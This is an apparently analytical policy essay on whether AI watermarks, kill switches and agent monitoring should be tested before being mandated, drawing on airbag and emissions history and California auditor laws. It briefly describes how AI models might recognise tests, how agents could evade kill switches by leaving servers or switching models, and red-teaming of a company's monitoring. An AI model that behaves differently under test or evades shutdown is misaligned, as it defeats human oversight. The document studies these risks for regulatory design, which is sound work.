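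European officials already knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre reported average emissions of two to four times the limit, and the Commission began designing a road test that year. The test became binding for new models in September 2017. It requires a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, split roughly equally among towns, rural roads and motorways. At first a car could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. Regulators later reduced the allowance to about 1.5 times the limit, leaving a margin partly because portable instruments are less precise.

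The road test also helps resolve a conflict that arose over truck brakes, where a court held that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could rely on. The European rules specify the limit and the permitted ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, but not the exact route and traffic, so carmakers know what they have to achieve but their software cannot easily predict the drive.

An AI company could cheat if it knew which accounts belonged to testers or when a test would take place. It could put a stronger watermark in the text it sent to those accounts, or assign its best staff to handle alarms during the week of a monitoring test. The model may also recognise a test without the company's help. Testers should therefore collect watermarked text through ordinary paid accounts, and a test standard should publish the pass mark but not the schedule.

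### Licensed assessors for AI

California has started by regulating the auditors. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, covers anyone who sells audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state AI law. From January 2029 these auditors must be on a state registry, and the public can report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove auditors who break the rules.

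The independence rules are fairly strict. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The enacted version forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends.

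The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations if they show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, but never on terms that depend on the result. The state must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

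SB 813 sets a deadline of January 1, 2028. Newsom's executive order moved the deadline for the verifier criteria forward to May 1, 2027, and gave the state until December 1, 2027 to do the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires a company to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers a modest incentive to do so, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405's definition of an audit also limits what its registry covers. An auditor could examine a company's hidden disclosures or a chatbot's suicide protocol, since California law requires both. State law does not yet require a kill switch, so an audit of one would probably fall outside AB 1405.

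SB 813 does not set a common test either. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, as verifiers would under the federal FRONTIER Act. An earlier version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI systems. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The enacted law instead gives the work to a state agency, with working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

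A company could also hire several verifiers and publish only a clean report. SB 813 requires verifiers to report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on which companies did badly. Suppose a kill switch has a fault, and each honest verifier has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that quietly hired five verifiers in turn would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one clean report. The state could largely prevent this by making verifiers register each assessment before they start and file the result.

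In November, Newsom's expert panel proposed closing some of these gaps. Large developers would have to undergo assessment. The state would license verifiers and could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise. Verifiers would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

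Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could see unredacted materials and records at any time, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, and would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but each developer would choose and retain its own verifier. This year the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire third parties for annual audits and give them all materials reasonably necessary. Those audits examine whether the developer follows the law and has adequate internal controls, so an auditor could complete one without activating a kill switch.

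### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Licensed assessors still have an interest in being hired again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Companies have let METR examine their systems voluntarily, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse the next examination.

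METR also depends on companies for materials. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the agents involved in the attack. In METR's earlier pilot study with four developers, the companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR. These arrangements show how much an outside assessor currently needs from the company it assesses, but they do not show that METR softened anything. Its review of Anthropic's risk report was quite critical.

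The California panel suggested that the state consider assigning assessors to companies. In a framework published in June, Anthropic proposed funding evaluators with government or pooled money so that they would not depend on any one developer.

There is good evidence from pollution control for not letting companies choose and pay their own testers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so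 random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

Gujarat had plenty of auditors to assign at random, but few firms can audit AI systems. Four trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. If only three firms can test a monitoring system and two of them have recently advised the developer, the state has only one left to assign.

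### Testing by the state

A state laboratory does not need to please clients, but it has to compete with AI companies for specialists. Administration alone is expensive. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That would have covered enrolling auditors and handling complaints, but no testing of AI systems.

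Britain already tests models through its AI Security Institute, and the United States does so under the executive order of June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the American scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. A company with weak safeguards could therefore decline to take part. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* adds that developers and the government will jointly choose third parties to preview the models, which gives companies some influence over who assesses their models.

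State testing can also expose company secrets. As WSGR Data Advisor notes, the scheme gives the government access to unreleased models, and the order makes that access conditional on protection against leaks and theft. A kill switch test could avoid this risk if officials visited the company and took nothing away.

### Why the EU lets companies test their own marks

The Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content relies mainly on tests that companies run themselves. A reasonable argument for this is that a company's engineers know how they embedded the mark and which alterations are likely to destroy it, while an outside laboratory may waste weeks on attacks that could never work. Laboratories also had no agreed test to run when the duty began.

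The need to protect detection keys is another reason to limit who carries out the tests. Anyone who has the secret key to a typical text watermark can detect the mark, but can also forge or remove it. If a company gave its key to ten laboratories and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. The company could then switch to a new key, but its detector would have to keep checking the old one to recognise earlier texts. Each extra key makes the detector more likely to flag human writing by mistake.

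Testers can check a watermark detector without having the key. A laboratory could generate 1,000 marked texts through ordinary accounts, paraphrase them, mix them with 3,000 texts by human writers, and send all 4,000 to the company's detector without saying which are which. If the company secretly lowered its threshold to find more marks, the detector would also flag more of the human texts, which the laboratory would see. The laboratory could also send some of the same texts through the detector that journalists and other approved users rely on, to check whether the company had prepared a special version for the test.

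Outside tests take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a full test cost €100,000, a start-up with €1 million in yearly revenue would spend a tenth of it on the test. Regulators could reduce this burden by testing a shared watermark once, so that each small firm would only have to show that it had installed the watermark properly. The largest providers, such as Google, produce much of the AI-generated content and could easily pay, so cost is a weak argument against outside tests for them.

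A modest change to the Code would require companies to keep their test files and settings so that an outsider could rerun the test. FMCSA's experience suggests that regulators should also repeat some of the tests from the outset, before the list of compliant products fills with ones that don't comply.

### Who could test each mechanism today

Outsiders need less help from the company to test watermarks than to test kill switches or monitoring. They need ordinary accounts to generate content, human-made work for comparison, and permission to use the detector enough times for the tests, which the Code's access rules should give approved researchers. A university group could therefore run most of the reliability and robustness tests now. To test a watermark against an attacker who knows its design, the group would also need the technical documents.

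Only the company can fully test its kill switch. Customers can check whether they can stop their own agents, and a cloud provider can check whether it can shut down a server. An outside assessor would need the right to order a stop without warning, a list of every running copy, and a contract that settles who pays if a drill ruins a customer's work. The assessor would also need evidence that does not come from the company's own control panel. Power and network records from the data centre would help. The assessor could also start 100 harmless agents through customer accounts in different regions and see whether they all stopped. This would not test the company's internal research systems, where the September incident at OpenAI took place. To test those, an assessor would probably have to work on site, which Newsom's order asked the experts to consider.

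Outside assessors can usefully test monitoring when the company cooperates. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. To test the whole monitoring chain with planted cases, assessors would need permission to run live agents inside the company. They would not have to read customers' conversations, because they would track only their own cases. Measuring false alarms does require ordinary traffic. The company could remove identifying details from a random sample of flagged cases and let the assessors judge how many were harmless.

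## Should testing come before the mandate?

The case for testing a safety mechanism before the law requires it rests on four premises:

1. A mechanism that nobody has tested may not work.
2. A law that requires a mechanism that doesn't work does harm.
3. Tests can reveal the failure in advance.
4. Waiting for the tests costs less than a bad mandate.

The disagreement over whether testing should come before the mandate is mostly about how much tests can reveal and how much the public loses while waiting for them. Few people dispute that untested safety mechanisms can fail.

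### An untested mechanism may not work

Truck brakes and locator beacons failed in service after officials had judged them ready. Similarly, OpenAI released a program for detecting AI-written text and then withdrew it because it was unreliable, according to Nemecek and colleagues.

However, people can know a good deal about a mechanism without a standard test. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that lawmakers can draw on theory, simulation and history as well as observed harm. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Governor Newsom had asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included a shutdown requirement.

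Some kill switches are simple enough to judge this way. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says stopping a system in one building could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting its power or internet access. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, is much more pessimistic about agents. The harness around a model needs only 20 to 30 lines of code, can run anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. Nguyen thinks only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping one.

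Vermeer and Nguyen may both be right, because they are describing different tasks. Lawmakers could be nearly certain that a company can stop a model running on its own servers, yet doubt that anyone can stop an agent that has left those servers.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut an escaped system's electricity fast enough. In two recent events, on-site backup power also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. A trial of an emergency power cut would probably have to include lawyers as well as engineers.

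### A mandate that fails does harm

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears that companies would do only what a government rule requires and stop competing to be safer. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls the likely result "a sort of false baseline of safety".

Testing before the mandate answers only part of this objection. A good test makes the baseline less misleading, but a company can still do only enough to pass. Published grades would help more. NHTSA's five-star ratings let car buyers compare models that all meet the legal minimum. A regulator could publish how many watermarks survive paraphrasing or how long each company takes to halt an agent.

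A failed mandate also takes up money and attention that people could have spent on something better. Even a device that works can be a poor use of money. The economists Levitt and Porter estimated the cost of saving one life at about $30,000 with seat belts and $1.6 million with airbags. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's history of American car safety rules, uses NHTSA's figures for lives saved in connection with the agency's standards between 1983 and 2002. It attributes about 60% of those lives to seat belts and 4.6% to airbags, although many cars on the road then had no airbags.

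A third kind of harm is lock-in, because an agency that is unsure whether a device works will often find it easier to decline to require it than to repeal the requirement later. In a 1983 ruling on airbags, the US Supreme Court accepted that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard if it is unsure that the device works. An agency that repeals a standard has to give a fuller explanation.

But leaving a technology alone can lock in a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues describe how engineers designed the early internet for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines online, spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses persisted after the network became commercial and many more parties depended on the old design. AI agents are now connecting to one another and to other firms' systems, and it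 may be easier to build in a way to stop them now than in ten years.

The harm from a weak mechanism depends largely on whether people rely on it. A watermark detector that misses most paraphrased essays does little damage if teachers treat a negative result as inconclusive, but a lot if a court treats one as proof that a person wrote the text.

### Tests can reveal the failure in advance

Airbags are a good case for this premise because American officials planned a large trial and then dropped it. According to Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Secretary of Transportation William Coleman found in December 1976 that airbags and automatic belts were technically and economically feasible. He still suspended the requirement for them because he expected widespread public resistance, and he proposed a demonstration with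 up to 500,000 cars.

The plan was meant to win public acceptance, but it might also have revealed that airbags could kill children. *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (National Academies, 2026) gives airbag deaths by model year. The rate was highest for 1995 models, at about 0.8 deaths per million registered vehicles a year. At that rate, 500,000 cars on the road for three years would have had about 1.2 expected deaths and about a 70% chance of at least one. At the rate for 1992 models, about 0.2 per million, the chance would have been 27%.

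Investigators would also have had to recognise the cause. When reports of such deaths appeared in the early 1990s, NHTSA at first said the passengers died because they were unrestrained. It changed its position only after investigators documented deaths of children who were wearing seat belts. So a trial with 2,500 vehicles for every tractor in the truck brake study could still have missed the problem.

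The scale of the danger passenger airbags posed to children became clear only after the airbags were in wide use. By November 1996, according to NHTSA, they had saved an estimated 164 lives and killed 31 children, or about one child for every five people saved.

Trials on ordinary roads can reveal unforeseen dangers that are fairly common, while laboratory tests, such as those with child-sized dummies, can reveal rare dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Airbag deaths were both rare and unexpected, so both kinds of test could miss them. An AI agent that finds an unforeseen way round a kill switch may be a similar case, so lawmakers can't rely on testing beforehand to find every serious fault.

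In *Air Bags*, Kazman draws the opposite lesson from the same history. As a lawyer, Kazman helped sue the government for requiring airbags without extensive field testing, and lost. Kazman later wrote that airbags save lives on balance, but far fewer than NHTSA predicted and with greater risks than it admitted.

The figures partly support Kazman. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it credited airbags with saving 2,473 lives in 2002. But the earlier figure also covered automatic belts, and far fewer people wore ordinary seat belts in 1977.

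### Waiting costs less than a bad mandate

Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, decided within months that the demonstration was unnecessary. In 1977 Adams ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA postponed the rule by a year and then repealed it.

NHTSA still thought the technology worked, but the carmakers' plans had changed. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency no longer thought it could predict a significant rise in belt use, and it didn't want to impose a cost of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit. It also feared that an ineffective rule would turn the public against later ones.

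The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags alone, since it still regarded them as effective. A majority of five also held that it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. NHTSA could repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty, but it had to explain the evidence and generally had to justify acting before it looked for more. Justice White also noted that the agency had originally approved only non-detachable belts and had allowed detachable ones at a manufacturer's request. NHTSA then repealed the rule partly because the industry preferred that weaker design.

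A new rule followed in 1984, with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to the Department of Justice.

Estimates of how many people died because of the delay vary widely. Center for Effective Government's *Airbags Have Saved Tens of Thousands of Americans* estimates 90,000 deaths over 20 years. The advocacy group took 45,000 road deaths a year, assumed that 90% were in front seats, and multiplied by an 11% reduction in risk. The result, about 4,500 lives a year, assumes that every car on the road would have had airbags from 1974.

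The 90% figure looks far too high, because road deaths include pedestrians, motorcyclists and back-seat passengers. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher whose book appears on Science Serving Society, calculates that airbags cut the risk of death by 10% for 47% of road users in 2003. That would prevent almost 5% of all road deaths, or about 2,100 in a year with 45,000. Over 20 years, it would save about 42,000 lives, less than half of the group's figure.

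Each model year sold without airbags leads to roughly as many extra deaths as airbags would prevent in one year if every car had them. These deaths are spread over the years those cars are in use, so the slow replacement of old cars mostly affects when people die, not how many. The 1977 rule would have covered all new cars six model years before the 1984 rule did. At 2,100 lives per model year, its repeal led to about 13,000 deaths if carmakers would otherwise have fitted airbags, and fewer if they would have fitted detachable belts.

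These numbers are large, but they mostly reflect the harm from delay without testing. Nobody ran the 500,000-car trial, and decades later the airbags that reached the market still had a fault that killed children. The trial need not have delayed the mandate. Adams's rule gave carmakers about four years before the first cars had to comply, and officials could have run the trial in that time and then adjusted the rule.

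Companies can gain from a delay even if no one learns anything from it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco firms supported organisations that called for more studies of smoking, while the firms' own research confirmed the harm. They say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. Mashaw and Harfst quote a car industry executive who reportedly said the industry opposed even minor safety rules because regulators tied up in little things would "never get to the big ones".

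A strict requirement to test first can also prevent the mandate entirely. In NHTSA's first decade, courts asked for evidence that the devices it wanted to require worked on real roads, but hardly anyone would fit them until the law required it. NHTSA lost six of ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency then turned to requiring what carmakers were already installing. Of 18 life-saving car technologies connected with its standards, 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the rule took effect. They think deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives".

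AI regulators could end up in the same position. If they required only what companies have already tried at scale, they could make every provider mark its text roughly as Google does, but they couldn't require a mark that survives paraphrasing. Such a rule would still help with companies that don't mark their text at all.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Mandating a mechanism before testing it can do harm if it fails, while testing first delays the benefit if it works. The choice depends on five quantities, which a simple formula can combine. Let p be the chance that the mechanism works, B the yearly benefit if it does, and K the yearly harm from a failed mandate. Let r be the number of years until a failed mandate is corrected, and t the number of years that testing takes.

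If lawmakers mandate the mechanism at once, it fails with probability 1 − p and does harm for r years, so the expected cost is (1 − p)Kr. If they test first, they lose t years of benefit whenever the mechanism would have worked, so the expected cost is pBt. Testing first is better when

(1 − p)Kr > pBt

If the mechanism has a 70% chance of working and testing takes a year, the condition becomes 0.3Kr > 0.7B, or K > 2.33B / r. If a failed mandate stays in place for ten years, testing first is better when the yearly harm exceeds 0.23B, about a quarter of the yearly benefit. If lawmakers can correct the failure within a year, the yearly harm has to exceed 2.3B. The table gives the threshold for other combinations, with p still at 0.7.

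| Time spent testing | Failure corrected in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.58B | 0.19B | 0.06B |
| 1 year | 2.3B | 0.78B | 0.23B |
| 5 years | 11.7B | 3.9B | 1.2B |

Whether testing should come before the mandate depends on how long the testing would take compared with how long a mistake in the mandate would last. For example, it is almost always worth spending three months on a test that may prevent a ten-year mistake, but almost never worth waiting five years to avoid one that lawmakers could correct in a year.

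The formula assumes that the test finds every mechanism that would fail. If it finds only half of them, the left-hand side halves and every figure in the table doubles. If waiting produces no test, as with airbags, the left-hand side is zero and waiting can't be justified. If a failed mechanism is cheap and nobody relies on it, K is close to zero and lawmakers may as well require it now.

Delaying a working airbag mandate by a year would have led to around 2,100 more deaths, about seven times the 290 or so that airbags caused in low-speed crashes. Counting lives alone, even a trial that prevented all 290 deaths would not have been worth a year's delay. Some people will object that it is worse for a device the government requires to kill a child than for an adult to die without one. They can give deaths caused by the device more weight, but the weight would have to be about seven to change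 the answer.

For AI mechanisms, the inputs are much less certain. People who think an escaped AI could soon cause a catastrophe will put B very high for kill switches and want a mandate now. Frazier cites a poll taken after this summer's incidents in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Thierer puts K high because he fears the government would misuse a shutdown power. *What is a kill switch* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, which means a low p. These people could all accept the formula and still disagree about the law.

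The time to correct a failure is easier to estimate, because lawmakers partly control it. A mandate without testing could leave a broken kill switch in place for ten years. If the law required regular drills that found and fixed faults within three months, the harm would have to exceed 9.3B to justify waiting a year. The realistic alternative to testing first is therefore a mandate that requires testing from its first day.

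### Designs between the two

Lawmakers can change the terms of the formula through the way they write the law.

Putting the test method in the same rule as the mandate, as with bottle caps, removes most of the wait and tells companies from the start what they have to pass. But the method has to be good enough to survive a legal challenge. Mashaw and Harfst report that in 1972 a court struck down most of NHTSA's first rule on automatic protection because the test was not objective enough. The ruling left in place the seat-belt interlock, the device the public hated most.

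With *staged thresholds*, companies first have to meet a modest standard, which rises on fixed dates. Early failures do less harm because the rule requires less at first. Adams's 1977 rule similarly started with large cars. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold, since a measure that suits one generation of AI may not suit the next.

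In a *sandbox*, a few companies try a mechanism under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from penalties. The main weakness is that volunteers are seldom typical. Surveys found that drivers whose cars had automatic seat belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts, but NHTSA set the results aside because those cars also had interlocks and their buyers were unusual. An AI company that volunteers its kill switch for inspection probably has a better one than its rivals. As a variation on the sandbox, American pesticide law lets regulators register some products conditionally.

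A fixed fallback date limits how long testing can last. But the date can arrive before the standards are ready, as may happen with the EU's high-risk duties, so the law should also name a default test, however crude, that applies if nobody has agreed on a better one by then. Companies that dislike the crude test would have a reason to help write its replacement.

A fallback that depends on other people's decisions is riskier. According to Automotive Fleet, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole tried to placate opponents of the 1984 rule by promising to rescind it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. The Center for Effective Government reports that insurance and consumer groups then lobbied state legislatures for laws that would keep the rule from being rescinded. The condition gave both sides a reason to fight over the wording of belt laws.

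A mandatory review limits how long a bad rule survives. It works best when the rule also makes companies collect the evidence reviewers will need, an approach Bommasani and colleagues call evidence-generating policy. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for yearly renewal but not for collecting this evidence. A clause that ends the rule unless the regulator justifies keeping it would be stronger, but an understaffed regulator might then lose a good rule by missing a deadline.

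### Applying them to the three mechanisms

| Mechanism | Require now | Try out first | Fallback and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks | Marking, a limit on false positives, and reported scores for each kind of alteration | Pass marks for paraphrase and deliberate attack | A default test on a fixed date; yearly review |
| Kill switches | A stop for the company's own servers, with drills | Stopping agents on other firms' machines | A joint plan due by a fixed date; review after each exercise or real order |
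| Monitoring | Planted cases, with the results reported to the regulator | A minimum detection rate for the whole chain | A minimum set after a year of reports, then raised |

**Watermarks.** The EU already requires AI-generated content to be marked, so it can no longer test before the mandate, but the Commission could set a date after which a default test replaces companies' own benchmarks. The test could use shared sets of human and AI-generated content.

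Such a test would take months at most, because laboratories can run it in bulk. The table above suggests that a test this short is worth having even if weak watermarks do little harm. The first binding threshold should probably be the limit on false positives, since wrongly accusing a student does more damage than missing a watermarked essay. A passing score for paraphrased text can wait, because almost every provider would currently fail to meet any useful threshold.

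Lawmakers don't need a long trial before requiring companies to have kill switches for their own models. OpenAI has a working system for stopping models in its research, and Anthropic withdrew two models from public use in June. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has suggested that society might eventually want rules on kill switches, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The law could require kill switches and drills to test them at the same time.

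A stop that is too broad can also cause harm. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the June withdrawal cut off users in the United Kingdom without warning. The first drills should therefore include narrow stops as well as full ones.

The case for testing first is stronger for stopping an agent that has escaped to other firms' machines. Nobody knows how well this would work, and a hasty rule could give officials broad powers over networks and data centres without the means to use them well. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. A few model developers, cloud providers and agencies could run joint exercises with harmless agents, under a law that requires a working plan by a fixed date. Without that date, the exercises could be abandoned, as the 500,000-car trial was.

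The large developers already monitor their agents, so a mandate could begin by requiring them to measure how well that monitoring works. For the first year, each company would run planted test cases through its whole monitoring process and report the results to the regulator. The regulator would then use those results to set a minimum standard.

The regulator might set the minimum at whatever most companies already achieve, as NHTSA often did. A published schedule of increases would reduce this risk, though companies would have a reason to report low scores in the first year. Outside assessors could check for underreporting by planting some test cases of their own.

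California could do the same for companion chatbots by adding a set of test conversations before operators start filing yearly reports in July 2027. The first reports could then include the share of simulated crises in which the chatbot referred the user to help.
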